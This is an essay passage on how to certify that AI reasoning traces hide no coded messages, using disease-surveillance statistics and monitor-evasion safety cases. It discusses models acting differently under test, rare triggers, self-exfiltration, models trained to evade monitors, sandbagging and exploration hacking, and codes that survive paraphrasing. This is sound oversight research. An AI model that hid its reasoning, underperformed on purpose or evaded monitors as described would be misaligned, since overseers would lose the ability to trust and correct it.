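Even for a known scheme, the limit applies only to traces like those in the sample. A model might hide messages less often when it suspects a test. If it did so a tenth as often in tests as in ordinary use, the limit of 0.17% would become 1.7% for ordinary use, and if it never did so in tests, the test would set no limit for ordinary use. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that when OpenAI and Apollo Research removed a model's remarks about being tested from its traces, covert actions became more common, and when they added such remarks,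 covert actions became rarer. Those actions were not hidden messages, but the result is a good reason to sample traces from ordinary use as well as from tests.

Rare triggers are harder to detect. If a model hides messages only in response to a trigger found in one prompt out of a million, a random sample of 3,000 traces has a 0.3% chance of including it. Meletis and colleagues recommend concentrating a survey on the groups most likely to be infected. Suppose 1% of prompts concern the model's own oversight. A random sample of 3,000 traces would include about 30 of these, and finding nothing in them would only limit the altered share of that group to about 16%. Drawing 1,500 traces from the group would lower the limit to 0.33%, but this helps only if the tester has chosen the group that contains the trigger.

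Traces may also depend on one another. Suppose a tester collects 100 traces for each of 30 prompts, and the model hides messages on some prompts but never on others. With that many traces per prompt, the detector is almost certain to identify any affected prompt in the sample. If it finds none, the upper limit on the share of affected prompts is still about 10%, because the 3,000 traces come from only 30 prompts.

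A negative result can also go out of date. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, a study of polio in Nigeria, calculates the probability that a region is free of infection for one period at a time. A model stays the same until its developer updates it, but developers update models often and sometimes rely on earlier results. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic referred to its earlier assessment of Fable 5, a more capable model, and noted that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties. Such comparisons are reasonable for traits that change slowly, but a new training run could introduce a new code for hidden messages.

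Sometimes the model stays the same but the developer learns that a premise was wrong. Anthropic reported that traces could affect rewards in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's training episodes. Two months later, it disclosed that an error had exposed traces to the reward code in about 8% of Mythos Preview's episodes and had also affected Opus 4.6. It did not know whether the error had changed how Mythos Preview reasons.

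### Certificates that a tester could write

A useful certificate has to be specific. Meletis and colleagues list four things a disease survey must define in advance: what counts as a case, the population, the period and the design prevalence. For reasoning traces, a tester would have to state what counts as a hidden message, which model and prompts the claim covers, when the test took place and how large a share of altered traces the test could have missed. The table lists five possible claims, the premises each one needs and the findings that would defeat it.

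| Claim | Premises | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A named scheme is absent, or rarer than a stated limit | Planted examples show the detector's power; the traces are independent and typical of ordinary use; the tester can allow for false alarms | A variant that the detector misses; different behaviour under test; a rare trigger; an update to the model |
| Every scheme in a stated class is rare | A proof, or tests of the hardest cases, set a minimum power for the whole class | A member of the class that is harder to detect than any the tester tried |
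| Rewriting limits the payload to a stated number of bits | Later readers see only the rewritten text; the limit holds for every code the sender could use | A message carried by meaning; a code designed to survive the rewriter; use of the message before rewriting |
| The trace gives its author no advantage on a stated task | The tester can replay the trace and score decisions safely; the outside reader is equally able but does not know the code; any effect appears during the test | The wrong task; missing context; an outside reader that is too weak or knows the code; deliberate underperformance; a delayed effect |
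| The model cannot reason in disguise | Strong attempts to teach or prompt the skill failed, even with convenient codes and cover tasks | An easier cover task or code; deliberate failure; a more capable model |

The claims that rely on a detector cannot cover a perfectly secure scheme. The other three can, because they concern what survives rewriting, what a reader gains or what the model can do, but they need stronger premises. For example, the claim that the model cannot hide messages covers codes nobody has thought of only if the tests would have revealed any ability the model had.

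Sampling error also limits claims that are not based on counting alarms. Suppose a tester measures how much a trace helps its author and an outside reader by testing each with and without the trace, using 500 questions per condition, and finds that it helps both equally. If all four accuracies are about 80% and their errors are independent, the trace could still help the author by up to about six percentage points more than the reader, at 95% confidence. A certificate should state that bound instead of reporting no advantage.

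### Combining the claims in a safety case

A safety case sets out a developer's evidence that an AI system will probably not cause a catastrophe. Developers have mostly argued that their models lack the ability, but this argument becomes harder to make as models improve. Schulz's roadmap would replace it with evidence that the model cannot cause the harm without its reasoning trace, and that a monitor would notice if the model used the trace to work out how. The roadmap's example is self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself out of its developer's control.

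To test the first part, the developer gives the model the usual tests of dangerous abilities without letting it write out its reasoning. The model could still reason in its answer if only the trace is blocked, so the tests might accept only a single letter or program code without comments. The developer should also give the model meaningless filler text, which may help it reason silently, and train it to use that text. Otherwise, the tests could underestimate what the model can do.

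For the second part, the developer gives the model more and more help in evading the monitor. Emmons and colleagues had used this method earlier in 2025. They described the monitoring to the model, suggested ways to hide its reasoning and gave it an unmonitored place to plan. Next they used automated search to find better strategies, and then they trained the model by reinforcement learning to evade the monitor. With enough training, models evaded it completely.

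The argument holds even if the trace includes irrelevant text and omits reasoning about harmless matters, as long as the model cannot do the dangerous reasoning unseen. But each kind of catastrophe needs its own argument, and any route to catastrophe that needs no written reasoning requires a different kind of safety case.

An argument that depends on several premises is usually less certain than any one of them. Suppose a developer is 95% sure that self-exfiltration requires written reasoning, 90% sure that the model cannot disguise that reasoning, and 95% sure that the monitor would flag the reasoning if it were in plain language. The chance that at least one premise is false is then between 10% and 20%, depending on how much the possible failures overlap. If one is false, the argument no longer shows that the model can't escape, though the model still might not.

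One of Schulz's doubts about the plan is how much help a model should receive before testers conclude that it cannot evade a monitor. Schulz argues that if the monitor has to work during wide deployment, testers should include every kind of help that a prompt can give, because the model will probably encounter published descriptions of hiding methods. Reinforcement learning is harder to judge. Enough of it can teach evasion, so the developer has to show that ordinary training applied less pressure than the test did, and nobody has a rigorous way to compare the two.

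A model could also fail the tests on purpose. Schulz thought models in 2025 might already be able to sabotage every stage except reinforcement learning. Even there, a model could avoid trying the behaviour that training would reward, a tactic called exploration hacking. Without a reliable way to detect such tactics, the tests might be a critical weakness in the safety case. Schulz proposed the transfer-learning approach described earlier partly to avoid this problem.

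Paraphrasing could support the argument, but a model trained with a paraphraser may learn a code that survives paraphrasing. Schulz suggests training without a paraphraser and adding it only when the model is in use. If the model performs equally well, that is some evidence that it does not rely on a hidden code. If the model has learned a hidden code, the developer could train it with one paraphraser and deploy it with a very different one. The plan also depends on leading models continuing to produce reasoning that people or other models can read or translate.

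### Deciding on partial evidence

Developers have to decide how to use a model before anyone resolves these doubts. When Anthropic made that decision for Mythos Preview in April 2026, it was already using the model widely inside the company and had released it to a small group of customers. It had little confidence that any frontier model's trace fully accounts for its reasoning, so it relied on what it called a "much weaker claim", that Mythos Preview does not appear to reliably hide the step-by-step reasoning it does in its trace. If a topic is missing from the trace, the model probably cannot do complex sequential reasoning about it, and so should be considerably worse at tasks that need such reasoning when it has to do them covertly.

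Several findings supported this claim. The model could solve much longer mathematics problems with a trace than without one, and filler text gave it only limited help. Paraphrasing its mathematical traces did not reduce their value for training, though the result could have been the same if the traces had contained a hidden code. When the model wrote long traces, it completed a harmful side task unnoticed only about 3.8% of the time, up from roughly zero for earlier models. It also did not reliably keep a password secret through long conversations. Anthropic could not rule out that the model was deliberately underperforming in these secrecy tests.

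Anthropic combined these findings with evidence about the model's behaviour and the company's monitoring and security. A catastrophe would require the model to attempt something harmful and succeed, so evidence against either lowers the estimated risk. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low, though higher than for earlier models.

Disease control has a way to judge whether such evidence is enough. Meletis and colleagues describe the expected cost of error, which is the probability of wrongly declaring an area free of infection multiplied by the cost of the consequences. More testing is worthwhile as long as it reduces this expected cost by more than the testing costs. By this standard, imperfect evidence can justify using a model if other safeguards would limit the harm from a missed message and the developer could withdraw the model quickly. Such evidence is much harder to rely on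 if the decision would be difficult to reverse or a single missed plan could be catastrophic, because the expected harm from even a small error in the estimated probability could then outweigh the benefits.

The standard also becomes stricter as models improve. Anthropic found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and considered them tolerable for Mythos Preview but not for more capable models. Schulz and colleagues similarly want researchers to keep testing whether disguised reasoning is still hard to learn, and to look for the cause if it suddenly becomes easy. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its report on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The reason was greater uncertainty after incidents in which its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests, rather than a hidden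 message in a trace.
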